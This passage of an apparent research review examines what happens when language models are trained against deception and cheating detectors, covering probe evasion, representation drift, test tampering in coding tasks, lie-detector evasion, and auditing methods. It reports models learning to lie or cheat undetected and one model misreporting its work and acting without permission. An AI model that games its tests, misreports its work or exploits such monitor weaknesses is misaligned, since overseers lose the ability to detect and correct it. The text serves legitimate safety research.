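| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
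| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Only the first detector makes honesty clearly more rewarding than cheating. The probe would have been too weak to deter cheating even if its accuracy had never changed, so evasion can't fully explain its failure. The judge initially made honesty and cheating almost equally rewarding, while the 70% simulated detector made cheating much more rewarding. Yet the judge did no better than the simulated detector, so something must have happened to the judge during training.

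Cundy and Gleave's rewards make the same point more sharply. If a detector catches a share t of lies whatever the model does, lying earns

−1 × t + 2 × (1 − t) = 2 − 3t

on average, which beats the 1 point for honesty only when t is below a third. But reinforcement learning produced models that lied more than 85% of the time even when the detector had caught up to about 70% of the lies in the dataset. Against a detector with a true positive rate of 57%, an average lie from the dataset would have earned only 0.29, and the model lied in 93% of its replies. The model's lies were no longer average ones, and nearly all of them scored below the detector's threshold.

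### Errors that training can learn

A detector that misses 10% of cheats at random is hard to exploit because every cheat has the same chance of getting through. Another detector could have the same measured accuracy by always catching one kind of cheat, which makes up 90% of the total, and never catching the other kind. In the coding task, the first kind would then earn a reward of 0.5 and the second 3.5, so training would steadily replace the first with the second. By the end of training, the miss rate could rise from 10% to 100% even though the detector hasn't changed.

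The correlation between a detector's errors is therefore a better guide than its initial accuracy to whether it will keep working when models are trained against it. For this reason, Wong and colleagues recommend testing judges for robustness and uncorrelated errors as well as accuracy.

Their comparison of judges supports this. Before training, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, two large models with public weights, each caught 67% of cheats and had an accuracy of about 85%. After training against GLM 5.1, the small model solved 19.4% of test problems with the loophole closed, compared with 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B. In general, the more capable judges lost less accuracy during training. Letting judges reason before answering helped one and hurt the other.

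The judges also shared weaknesses. In the three runs where Wong and colleagues checked this, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three other judges that played no part in the training fell by 30–34% on the same answers. Even a second judge from a different company may therefore add little. Wong and colleagues suggest that the judges or their instructions may have been too weak, in which case stronger ones might fix the problem.

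Nobody can build the simulated detectors for real use, because they need the true answer before they add errors. The experiment also compared only perfectly random errors with the errors the real detectors made. It didn't vary the correlation gradually, so it doesn't show how much correlation a detector can tolerate.

### Representation drift

To measure how much training has changed a model's internal encoding, Wong and colleagues use representation drift, which is

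drift = probe score on the trained model's activations − probe score on the original model's activations

for the same text. If an answer scores 0.60 when the original model processes it and 0.36 when the trained model does, the drift is −0.24. That was the average in coding runs with a penalty on the probe's score.

In those runs, the model first learned to cheat in ways the probe had never been good at catching. Drift came later, when cheating was already common, and was concentrated at the layer the probe read and a nearby earlier layer. Probes at more distant layers showed little drift or a slight drift in the opposite direction, which suggests that the rest of the network still held a usable signal.

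Drift can also occur in a model that never cheats. Wong and colleagues built a much better probe, with an AUROC of 0.98, from the cheating solutions of their first three runs. When they repeated those runs with the new probe as a penalty, there was no cheating and no drift. In seven runs with new seeds, the probe also suppressed cheating, but the average drift was −0.32, larger than with the original probe.

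In another run, drift made a detector worse at catching cheating even though the model never cheated. Wong and colleagues set the original probe's threshold low enough that it initially flagged about 60% of answers, all of them false alarms. Training penalized these flags, and they gradually disappeared until the probe flagged almost nothing. Over the same run, the share of stored cheating solutions that the probe caught fell from 89% to 48%. Anyone watching only the training run would have missed this decline, because they would have seen an honest model and a detector making fewer mistakes.

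Drift had less opportunity to affect the results of the other two studies. Cundy and Gleave ran their detector on the original model's activations, so the trained models could evade it only by changing what they wrote. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how reliable a probe remains when it reads the model in training, which is how a developer would most naturally use one. Wehner and Fritz note in their survey of earlier work that dedicated stress tests have also found that models can evade activation monitors.

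### How hard should the detector push?

A penalty has to be large enough to deter cheating. Wong and colleagues compared the detector's penalty with the rest of the reward during the first 20 training steps. Runs with relatively larger penalties were less likely to end in cheating (a correlation of −0.65). Larger penalties also went with more drift, but that relationship was weaker (−0.24).

When penalties were small or rare, the model cheated and incurred them without first evading the detector. Wong and colleagues also tested a penalty proportional to the probe's score, weighted up to twice as heavily as a correct answer. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped producing useful answers because avoiding the penalty affected its reward more than solving the problem did. Such collapses were rare, however, across all 670 training runs in the study.

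A gentler option, called screening, is to drop flagged answers from training, so that they get neither a reward nor a penalty. With screening, probes showed no drift, because the model no longer gains anything by turning a flagged answer into an unflagged one of the same quality. Some runs still ended in cheating because the probe's blind spots remained. Screening with a judge did no better than a penalty.

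*Drop the Act* (2026) reports a similar result for a different behaviour, in which a model keeps up a show of reasoning after it has settled on an answer. The paper used a probe to filter such examples out of the training data. The behaviour became less common, and the unchanged probe still perfectly separated performed reasoning from genuine reasoning on the trained model's outputs (AUROC 1.000).

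Screening out cheating answers can fail even with a perfect detector. Wong and colleagues used the true labels to remove every successful cheat from the training data, but four of ten runs still ended in cheating. Their definition of cheating excluded answers that tampered with the tests but were correct anyway, and answers that tried to tamper with the tests and failed. Those answers stayed in the training data and continued to reinforce tampering. Screening only withholds reward for cheating, whereas a penalty would have discouraged it.

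#### False alarms

False alarms seem to matter more under a penalty than under screening. In Cundy and Gleave's main design, a careful reviewer checks every flagged reply, so an honest reply never loses points. They also tried skipping the review and penalising every flagged reply automatically. The results were similar for detectors that caught between 50% and 90% of lies. Above 90%, false alarms became common and lying increased again. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the false alarms gave the model extra information about how the detector worked, but they call these results preliminary, and one unusual run accounts for part of the increase.

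This fits the coding run in which the model never cheated but learned to stop triggering the probe's false alarms. It also helps make sense of Wong and colleagues' advice to set a low threshold, which catches most cheats, and accept many false alarms. That advice looks safest with screening, where a false alarm wastes an example but creates no pressure to change the probe's reading.

#### Staying close to an honest model

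Cundy and Gleave also penalised KL divergence from the starting model, multiplied by a coefficient β. Under the intended rewards, an undetected lie earns 1 point more than the truth, so lying is worthwhile only if it requires a divergence of less than 1/β. That limit is 10 at their usual β of 0.1 and 1,000 at a β of 0.001.

When the detector caught about 70% of lies, the outcome depended on this coefficient, β. With β below 0.05, about 90% of replies were undetected lies. As β rose, the rate of lying fell towards zero. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, β made much less difference, and the models were mostly honest whether β was low or high.

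The penalty worked because the starting model was mostly honest, but it would preserve dishonesty in a starting model just as well. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that large developers would accept it, since reasoning models are increasingly trained with smaller values of β.

### Learning from fixed examples

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and is trained on their scores. This is on-policy training, so the model can by chance produce an answer that evades the detector, and training can then make similar answers more likely. Off-policy training uses a fixed set of answers. The main off-policy method here is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

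In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time for realistic detectors, and the rate rose gradually as the detector got worse. With reinforcement learning, the lying rate jumped to over 85% once the detector caught less than about 70–75% of lies. Changing β had no clear effect on the DPO results.

The DPO models seem to have copied how often the labellers preferred lies, without learning which lies got past the detector. Cundy and Gleave say that a model matching the labellers' preference rate would lie 5% of the time if the detector caught every lie and 73% if it caught none, though their formula actually gives about 12% for the first figure. For a detector that catches 82% of lies, the expected rate is roughly 17–23%, depending on which first figure is used. The DPO model lied in 15% of replies.

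Better learning may weaken this protection. When Cundy and Gleave made the reward model more accurate by including in its input which lies the detector had caught, the trained model lied more often against the same detector. They found no clear trend with the trained model's size, but they tested only three sizes, up to 8 billion parameters.

#### Does preference training protect the probe?

Wehner and Fritz's use of DPO involved the probe more directly. The original model wrote five replies to each toxic comment, and the probe picked the least and most toxic as the preferred and rejected replies. For comparison, they did the same with a text classifier in place of the probe.

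They also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a given text. The text here was toxic, and the question was whether a probe could limit the damage. They trained the model to minimise

L = L_text + λ × p

where L_text measures how badly the model predicts the text, p is the toxicity the probe reports and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a simple reward penalty, this formula tells the training process exactly which change in the activations would lower the probe's score.

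The table shows the results. Held-out probes never influenced the training, and Wehner and Fritz fitted the retrained probes afterwards, on the finished model.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, probes used in training | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | n/a | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
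| Supervised, no probe penalty | 38% | n/a | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The original model gave toxic replies 22–23% of the time. DPO with a probe reduced this by more than a third, and toxicity stayed easier to detect than after DPO with a text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO favors keeping the internal features the probe uses, because the model must distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. Supervised training can satisfy its penalty by moving the activations directly. The probe used in that training did lose a little accuracy, but toxicity remained easy to detect in all the supervised models. The difference from DPO is that using a probe gave supervised training no advantage.

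A simpler explanation for DPO's good result is that the probe scored the original model's replies before training began, so, as in Cundy and Gleave's study, the trained model could not improve the scores by changing its activations. That doesn't explain why the text classifier did worse. The classifier may have removed the most obviously toxic replies, leaving milder ones that are harder for any probe to separate.

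The gap between 11% and 14% may also be noise. Wehner and Fritz ran each version once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the gap is only three replies. They describe their results as noisy and say they can't tell whether the DPO model stopped producing toxic thoughts or only toxic replies.

### Easier problems and weak detectors

The developer can also make honest work more rewarding. In the coding task, if the detector's accuracy is a for both cheats and honest attempts, and honest attempts succeed with probability s, honesty pays better when

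a > 1 − s/2

With a success rate of 20%, the detector needs to be at least 90% accurate. With a success rate of 50%, 75% is enough.

Wong and colleagues tested this by replacing hard problems with easier ones. Without a detector, every run on the hardest set, where the model initially solved 20% of problems, ended in cheating. Only 60% of runs did so on the easiest set, where the model initially solved 49%, and cheating began about 70 steps later on average. Training the easy runs for twice as long barely changed the result, which suggests that the easier problems prevented some cheating rather than just delaying it. Easier problems also helped in runs with detectors.

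This improvement takes few resources and puts no extra pressure on the detector. It is limited because developers usually want models to learn to solve hard problems.

Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems with lower thresholds. They also screened the probes and used a more capable judge. In the medical task, the original probe penalty did not reduce cheating. The improved version reduced it by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered performance by only about 1 point. The improved judge reduced cheating equally well, with no loss in performance.

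The probe that achieved this was poor by ordinary standards. Its AUROC on the medical task was 0.65, and at the lower threshold it flagged 75% of cheating replies but also 48% of honest ones. In an audit, a flag would raise the estimated probability of cheating from 10% to only about 15%. The probe could still work as a screen, because discarding half the honest replies does little harm when the model can always write more.

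Probes did worse on the biography task. The improved probe cut cheating by only 9 points, and screening and easier prompts made its results slightly worse. The improved judge cut cheating by 86 points, which practically eliminated it. On average, 32% of the claims in the biographies written after training with the judge were verifiably correct, compared with 11% without a detector and 49% without the loophole. Wong and colleagues say that no method fully prevented cheating without some loss of performance. They studied only one small model, on tasks where they knew the loophole and could label every answer. A developer facing a new kind of cheating would rarely have either advantage.

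### How much bad behaviour went undetected?

Cundy and Gleave's data come closest to allowing a comparison of the rate of undetected lies before and after training. The original Llama model lied in 22% of its replies to their questions. The table is based on the assumption that each detector initially caught the model's own lies as often as it caught lies in the dataset.

| Training and detector | Lies before | Lies after | Undetected before | Detection needed after training to break even |
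|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, catches 57% | 22% | 93% | 9% | 90% |
| Reinforcement learning, catches 95% | 22% | 8% | 1% | 86% |
| DPO, catches 82% | 22% | 15% | 4% | 74% |

In the first case, nearly all the lies got past the detector, so the undetected rate rose from about 9% to around 90%. A lower threshold would have caught many of them, because the lies still scored higher than honest replies, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

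In the second case, lying fell by almost two-thirds, but undetected lying may have increased. Cundy and Gleave report that the trained models evaded the detector used in their training with very high probability, and this model's replies scored much like honest ones. If the detector missed most of the remaining lies, the rate of undetected lies rose from about 1% to as much as 8%.

That conclusion is fragile. It rests on about eight lies in 100 replies, and GPT-4o's grades for the replies matched human grades only 91% of the time. Some of the eight may have been honest replies that GPT-4o misgraded, and these would look honest to the detector too. The baseline is also debatable. The simulated labellers preferred undetected lies, so the same training without a detector would probably have produced a model that lied most of the time. Compared with that, lying in 8% of replies is a large improvement,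 even if the detector misses every lie.

Cundy and Gleave describe the lie detector's scores for the DPO model as clearly elevated, but they don't give the share of lies it caught after training. That share might be above or below the 74% needed.

Wong and colleagues mostly report the share of runs that ended in cheating, without a matching miss rate for the final models. Their figures for the biography task suggest that roughly half of all biographies would have been undetected cheats with the improved probe, because the model ended up cheating in about 77% of them and probes caught only about 30% of the cheating as it took hold. In the run where the model never cheated, the rate of undetected cheating was zero throughout, but the miss rate on stored cheats rose from 11% to 52%. If that model later began to cheat, its rate of undetected cheating would be higher than that of a model with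 the original 11% miss rate, unless it cheated no more than about a fifth as often.

Wehner and Fritz's data don't show whether more toxicity went undetected after training, because AUROC doesn't determine the miss rate at a particular threshold. DPO with one probe cut toxicity from 23% to 14%, so undetected toxicity would have increased only if the miss rate rose by a factor of more than about 1.6. The AUROC of 0.98 doesn't show whether it did. Wehner and Fritz think training lowered all the probe's scores but kept their order. If so, the old threshold would miss more toxicity, and a new threshold would restore much of the lost detection.

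*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports an example of this problem in models that nobody had trained against a probe. Before training, a probe was 99% accurate at detecting whether a problem's answer was derivable, and a score above zero meant that the answer was derivable. After reinforcement learning went wrong in ten runs, the average score for underivable problems was between +2 and +13. Derivable problems scored higher, at +22 to +27, so the AUROC remained between 0.92 and 0.99. An overseer who checked only the AUROC would have thought the probe still worked, but at its original threshold it classified most underivable problems as derivable.

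## Should a detector be used in training or only to test the finished model?

A developer with a working deception detector can make it part of the training reward, or can hold it out of training and use it only to test finished models. Either way the developer ends up keeping models that pass, so one might expect both uses to spoil the detector equally. Matt MacDermott argues that they don't, and *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a long essay on using imperfect measures in training, discusses his argument among others. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.)

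### Filtering models and training them

MacDermott imagines a developer with a list of ideas for training an aligned model, most of them bad. A model trained with a random idea from the list has a 10% chance of being aligned. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

Suppose the developer trains one model after another, trying a random idea each time, and keeps the first that passes. Of 100 such models, 10 are aligned and 90 are misaligned. Nine from each group pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

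Suppose the developer instead penalizes the model for failing the test during training. MacDermott assumes that any misaligned model that fails is very close, in its weights, to a misaligned model that passes, so a small adjustment avoids the penalty. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance of alignment stays near 10%. He calls this result likely but not mathematically guaranteed, because nobody can be sure how the penalty changes the path that training takes.

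He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One stops strangers in the street, asks them to translate a sentence and pays the first who can. That person probably speaks French. The other puts the sentence and the prize on a poster, so passers-by can look up the translation before collecting.

MacDermott concludes that training against a misalignment detector is "doomed". That seems too strong, since some of the models in the last section did behave better after such training. In his example, the detector would catch 81 misaligned models out of 100. If training made 40 of them aligned and taught the other 41 to evade the detector, half of all the models would be aligned, the same share as if the detector were only used to filter out models that fail. So training does better than filtering if it aligns more than about half of the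 models that the detector would have caught. A smaller improvement is enough if passing is still some evidence of alignment after training. Before training, a pass multiplies the odds of alignment by 9. If training reduces that factor to 3 instead of 1, the share of aligned models has to rise only from 10% to 25% to match filtering.

Filtering is also expensive. Only 18 of the 100 models pass, so the developer needs between five and six training runs on average to get one that passes. A company that can afford only three runs of its largest model would have no passing model 55% of the time, and would then be under pressure to release one that failed.

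### Weak tests and repeated attempts

MacDermott accepts that the real numbers could be much worse than his. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, filtering raises the chance that a model is aligned to just 2%.

Several independent tests would help, because each one a model passes multiplies the odds that it is aligned. Seven tests that each double the odds would raise a 1% chance of alignment to 56%. But if aligned models pass each test 90% of the time, the developer would need about 118 training runs to find one model that passed all seven. Better tests need far fewer runs. With MacDermott's original numbers, two independent tests raise the chance of alignment to 90% and require about 11 runs.

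Real tests are unlikely to be independent. When Wong and colleagues trained a model against one judge, three other judges lost accuracy on the same answers.

The training ideas probably aren't independent either, since they come from people who read the same research and build similar models. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is fairly easy and half of the ideas work, and an 80% chance that it is so hard that none do. A random idea still has a 10% chance of working. But each failed test is evidence that alignment is hard, so an idea that passes after several others have failed is less likely to work than one that passes on the first attempt.

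| Attempt on which a model first passes | Chance that it is aligned |
|---|---|
| First | 50% |
| Second | 37% |
| Third | 25% |
| Sixth | 6% |

If the ideas were independent, every row would be 50%. Here, a developer who keeps trying until a model passes ends up with an aligned model only 18% of the time, because even if no idea works, a misaligned model will eventually pass by luck. This happens even if no model evades the detector. The remedy is to decide beforehand how many attempts to allow.

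### How a test becomes part of training

MacDermott says that developers use the scores of earlier attempts to decide which training method to try next, and that they usually want the highest score they can get, not just a pass. Each redesign can therefore carry information about the held-out detector into the next model. He argues that in ordinary machine learning this causes much less overfitting than training on the test directly. That is a fair point, but it may not carry over to a model with aims that give it a reason to pass, which an image classifier doesn't have.

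OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent example. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI cancelled the release but hopes to run more reinforcement learning on the same base model. That is a reasonable response to a failed test, but the researchers will train the next version knowing how this one failed. A pass on the same tests will therefore be weaker evidence than a pass by a model whose developers had never seen the results.

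The same thing can happen to tests of safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), employees who used a long-running model inside the company found failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then used the failures to build new tests, improve the model's alignment and add monitoring. To evaluate the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and those they missed were all low-severity. Because OpenAI designed the safeguards around these failures, the result probably overstates how well they would catch new ones.

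A held-out detector can lose accuracy even when nobody looks at its results. The training data may include descriptions of the test, or the reward may include another detector that works in a similar way. A more capable model may also evade a detector that a weaker one couldn't.

#### A budget of looks

The more a developer learns from each test against a held-out detector, the faster the detector becomes less reliable. Suppose an outside evaluator keeps the detector and reports only "pass" or "fail", and the developer stops at the first pass. Before each redesign, the developer has learned only that every earlier design failed. Ten tests therefore cover at most ten designs, all of which the developer could have listed in advance. If each misaligned design has at most a 1% chance of passing, the chance that any of them passes is at most 10%. An overseer who would accept a 5% chance should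 allow five tests.

If the developer keeps looking for a better design after a pass, each verdict can lead to either of two new designs. Ten tests could then reach any of 1,023 designs, and the same calculation no longer guarantees anything. A numerical score gives the developer more information than a pass-or-fail verdict, and a list of the failed questions gives even more, because the developer can fix exactly those answers.

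The reusable holdout is a statistical method for making such a budget last longer. In simplified form, an analyst has one set of data that she can examine freely and another that she never sees. When she asks a question, such as how accurate a model is, a program computes the answer on both sets. If the answers roughly agree, it gives her the open set's answer, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden data. If they disagree, it gives her the hidden set's answer with a little random error added and deducts one from her budget. She can ask many questions as long as few of them reveal a disagreement. Once the budget runs out, she needs new hidden data.

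A developer could use its own detector as often as it liked, while an outside evaluator would intervene only when its held-out detector gave a clearly different result. After a fixed number of interventions, the evaluator would retire the held-out detector and build another.

The reusable holdout protects against overfitting to the particular cases in the hidden data, but it doesn't help if the two detectors share a blind spot, because they will agree about a model that evades both. Replacing a detector is also harder than collecting fresh data, since a new probe built in the same way from similar examples may have the same weaknesses as the old one. If redesigns tend to move models towards the detector's blind spots, the 1% figure in the example no longer holds, because each new design is more likely to pass than the one before, and even five looks may be too many.

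### The case for training on some measures

A developer can't keep every measure of good behaviour out of training, because training needs something to reward. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points out that the main methods for aligning language models already rely on imperfect measures. One such method is Anthropic's Constitutional AI. In its original form, a model answers prompts that are likely to produce harmful replies, criticises its own answers against a written principle and revises them. The developer trains the model on the revised answers, then uses reinforcement learning with a second model that rates replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Those ratings are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, and the model being trained can learn to exploit their errors just as it can learn to exploit a probe's.

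Neel Nanda, whom *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes, thinks developers are inconsistent about what they train on. They readily train on a model's behaviour but consider it bad practice to train on its chain of thought, and few train on its internals. "I see no fundamental reason behaviour should be fine and internals should be forbidden," he writes, adding that the answer depends on facts nobody has established yet. He also thinks internals could make some goals easier to specify, such as behaving well for the right reasons and not just because the model knows it is in training.

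The essay also quotes two opponents. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned ones that are harder to detect. Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability tools "the Most Forbidden Technique". He would train only on a model's final output, never on how the model produced it or on any tool for studying that process, because developers need those tools to notice when something has gone wrong. John Wentworth objects even to training on human ratings of a model's output, because he thinks this rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

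Developers have a practical reason to treat behaviour and internals differently, though Nanda is right that the distinction isn't one of principle. They have to train on outputs to get a useful model at all, but they can usually do without a probe in the reward. Keeping the probe only for testing therefore gives up less than keeping outputs only for testing would.

The essay tentatively favours training on some proxies and reserving others for evaluation. How well that works depends on whether the detectors fail on the same models. Suppose a developer has two detectors, A and B, each as accurate as MacDermott's test, and discards any model that fails a detector that was not used in training. The table covers the case where every model trained against A learns to pass it.

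| Share of misaligned models that B misses, among those that get past A | Aligned, if both are held out | Aligned, if training on A fixes nothing | Aligned, if training on A raises the aligned share from 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (unrelated failures) | 90% | 50% | 79% |
| 50% | 64% | 17% | 44% |
| 100% (B misses whatever A misses) | 47% | 9% | 28% |

In the top row, training on A can be a reasonable choice. The chance of alignment is 79% instead of 90%, but the developer needs about three training runs instead of eleven. If training on A raised the aligned share above 50%, it would be better than holding out both. In the bottom row, B adds nothing once the model has learned to evade A. The chance of alignment is 28%, slightly below the 30% that training achieved, because B sometimes rejects aligned models.

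A developer who wants to train on one detector (A) and hold out another (B) for testing should choose a B that fails in different ways from A, even if it is somewhat less accurate than the alternatives. Ideally, the developer would measure this by training a small model against A and checking how much B's accuracy falls. Two probes that read neighbouring layers and were trained on the same examples would be a poor pair.

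Timing may also matter. If a model's values become harder to change as training goes on, a crude proxy could help most early in training, while the model is too weak to fake it, but it could then be useless as a test of the finished model. The developer would accept a worse test in exchange for more aligned models. That could be a good trade, but only if the developer has another way to check that the values improved.

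### What developers say they do

The most detailed guidance on this comes from OpenAI. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. One of its proposed initial guidelines, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders, which score a model's work during training, should not be able to see the model's chain of thought. This is meant to avoid teaching models to evade anyone who monitors their reasoning. The recommendation doesn't show that every OpenAI run has followed it.

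The same guidelines recommend adjusting graders to penalise models for exploiting the training environment. OpenAI therefore wants to train against bad actions and keep the reasoning as a held-out signal. The guidelines also recommend tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested, and setting thresholds beyond which a run can't proceed.

A developer that intends to hide a model's reasoning from graders can still expose it by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines one such case, in which graders saw the chain of thought in some training runs for recent OpenAI models. OpenAI found no clear sign that this had made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. Redwood Research also reports that a similar exposure affected 8% of reinforcement learning episodes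 for Anthropic's Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 models. Developers who want to reserve a signal for testing therefore need to check that the training code excludes it.

Excluding the detector from training may not be enough to keep it reliable, either. In earlier work, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale of current frontier models did not seem to make their reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they do write, and found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase that control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Both findings can be true because a model can gain the ability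 to disguise its reasoning before it has any reason to do so.

OpenAI also uses activation probes as the first layer of its monitoring system, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the probes screen activity for a more thorough review, but that in frontier reinforcement learning runs OpenAI skips the probes and sends activity straight to an AI reviewer, which reads the agent's reasoning and actions. Monitoring a training run this way doesn't make the reviewer's verdict part of the reward. But if engineers change the training whenever the reviewer finds something, the reviewer gradually becomes less independent of the models it monitors.

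Checks during training are likely to become more frequent. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, evaluates during training and before deployment how easy its models are to monitor, and holds a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. More checks give OpenAI more chances to stop a bad run early, but also more results that it may adapt its training to.

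Other developers' views are harder to determine. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* says that Anthropic has released few recent details of how it trains its models' character, and guesses that an AI judge still rates the models' outputs. Nanda works at Google DeepMind, but his argument for research on training with internals is his own view, not company policy.

Outsiders may soon be able to check part of this at OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and OpenAI will give it records of interventions in training. If those records include changes that researchers made after a failed test, Apollo could count how many times each detector's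 results have already influenced training. Another assessor, Goodfire, will analyze models' internals to help monitor and debug training runs. That work could influence training even if no probe is part of the reward, so its results would belong in the same count.

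## How can an auditor tell honest improvement from evasion or a broken probe?

In the earlier example, the detector flags 90% of bad cases and 5% of good ones, and the model behaves badly in 20% of cases. If training cuts the flag rate from 22% to 9.25%, bad behaviour may have dropped to 5% of cases, or it may be unchanged while the detector's catch rate for bad cases fell to about 26%. An auditor can't distinguish these from the flag rate alone, but bad behaviour goes undetected in 0.5% of all cases if the model improved and in almost 15% if the detector got worse.

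Statisticians call this an identification problem, because more data of the same kind won't settle it. The flag rate F is

F = bt + (1 − b)f

where b is the share of cases that are bad, t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate. One equation can't determine three unknowns. The false positive rate can change as well. If bad behaviour halved to 10% and false alarms almost disappeared, the detector would again flag about 9.25% of cases.

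Solving for b gives

b = (F − f) / (t − f)

so an auditor who knew the detector's current error rates could work out how much bad behaviour remains. The rates from before training don't help, since she is trying to find out whether they still hold. They may also have been wrong from the start, if the probe never measured what its makers thought it did.

### Planting cases with known answers

To measure t, the auditor can plant cases she knows are bad and count how many the detector flags. If it flags 90 out of 100, and she knows the other two rates, the rate of bad behaviour in the example is probably between 4.7% and 5.5%. If it flags only 26, the range is about 14% to 32%, which is much less precise but still rules out a fall to 5%.

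This works only if the detector catches planted cases as often as it catches the model's own bad behaviour. Training against a detector tends to make those rates differ, because the bad behaviour that survives is the kind the detector misses. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, a detector caught more than half of the lies in the dataset but missed nearly all of the lies that the trained models told. An auditor who tested that detector on the dataset would have thought it worked moderately well.

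The easiest way to plant a lie is to tell the model to lie, but a probe may respond to the instruction whether or not the model obeys it, as Kumar's probes did. On the largest model, the AUROC was 1.000 for successful lies and 0.998 for correct answers given despite the instruction. Kumar leans towards thinking that the probes simply detect the prompt. A misaligned model in real use would have no such instruction in its prompt, so a probe that catches every planted lie could still miss all of the model's real ones.

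### Probes that break without any pressure

Probes can also fail on a model that nobody has trained against them. Kumar trained probes on plain answers, then had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and formal academic prose. Each style had 200 honest and 200 deceptive replies.

| Gemma 3 model | AUROC, plain answers | Average AUROC, eight styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.000 | 0.65 |
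| 4B | 1.000 | 0.76 |
| 12B | 1.000 | 0.61 |
| 27B | 0.993 | 0.49 |

The probe on the largest model did no better than chance. Kumar argues that this happened because the probes had partly learned superficial differences between honest and deceptive answers, and larger models remove those differences by following style instructions more faithfully.

Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested new probes on the other four. The average AUROC on the unfamiliar styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the collapse.

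That conclusion seems too strong for the 27B model, because the new probe also read a different layer. At that layer, a probe trained only on plain answers already averaged an AUROC of 0.921 on the same four styles. Varied training data raised this to 0.983, so most of the recovery from 0.49 came with the change of layer. Probes at both layers had scored almost perfectly on plain answers, so an auditor who tested only on those would have had no reason to prefer one layer to the other.

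A change in the kind of deception can reduce a probe's performance even more than a change in style. The 27B probe trained on false factual answers had an AUROC of 0.147 on a dataset in which the model contradicts its own apparent beliefs, so it usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than dishonest ones.

If ordinary training changes how a model writes and its lies start to score lower on the probe, that still counts as evasion in the broad sense, even though nothing selected for the lower scores. This is easier to fix than evasion by a model under pressure to hide, because a probe trained on more varied data may work again and keep working.

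### Refitting the probe and adding a second detector

An auditor can refit the probe by training a new one on activations from the changed model. In the opening example, a refitted probe with the original error rates would flag 22% of cases if behaviour hadn't changed and 9.25% if it had improved. If the refitted probe catches planted cases that the old one misses, the activations still contain the information and the old probe is out of date, which is what representation drift would cause.

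If the refitted probe also fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may no longer encode the property in a form that a linear probe can read, or the auditor may have had too few examples. A model that really has improved will produce few examples of bad behaviour, so the auditor may have to plant some. If those are prompted lies, the refitted probe may again learn to recognise the prompt rather than the lying.

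The honest examples can mislead the auditor too. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that an auditor needs examples in which she is sure the model is behaving well and which resemble the cases she wants to judge. It is hard to meet both requirements. If the model is already deceptive in the conversations she labels as honest, its scores elsewhere will look low by comparison.

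The auditor can also estimate t, the share of bad cases the probe catches, by using a second detector of a different kind. Suppose a judge model that reads text flags some cases, reviewers confirm that 100 of them are bad, and the probe flagged 25 of those 100. If the two detectors' misses are unrelated, the probe catches about 25% of all bad cases. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in a second.

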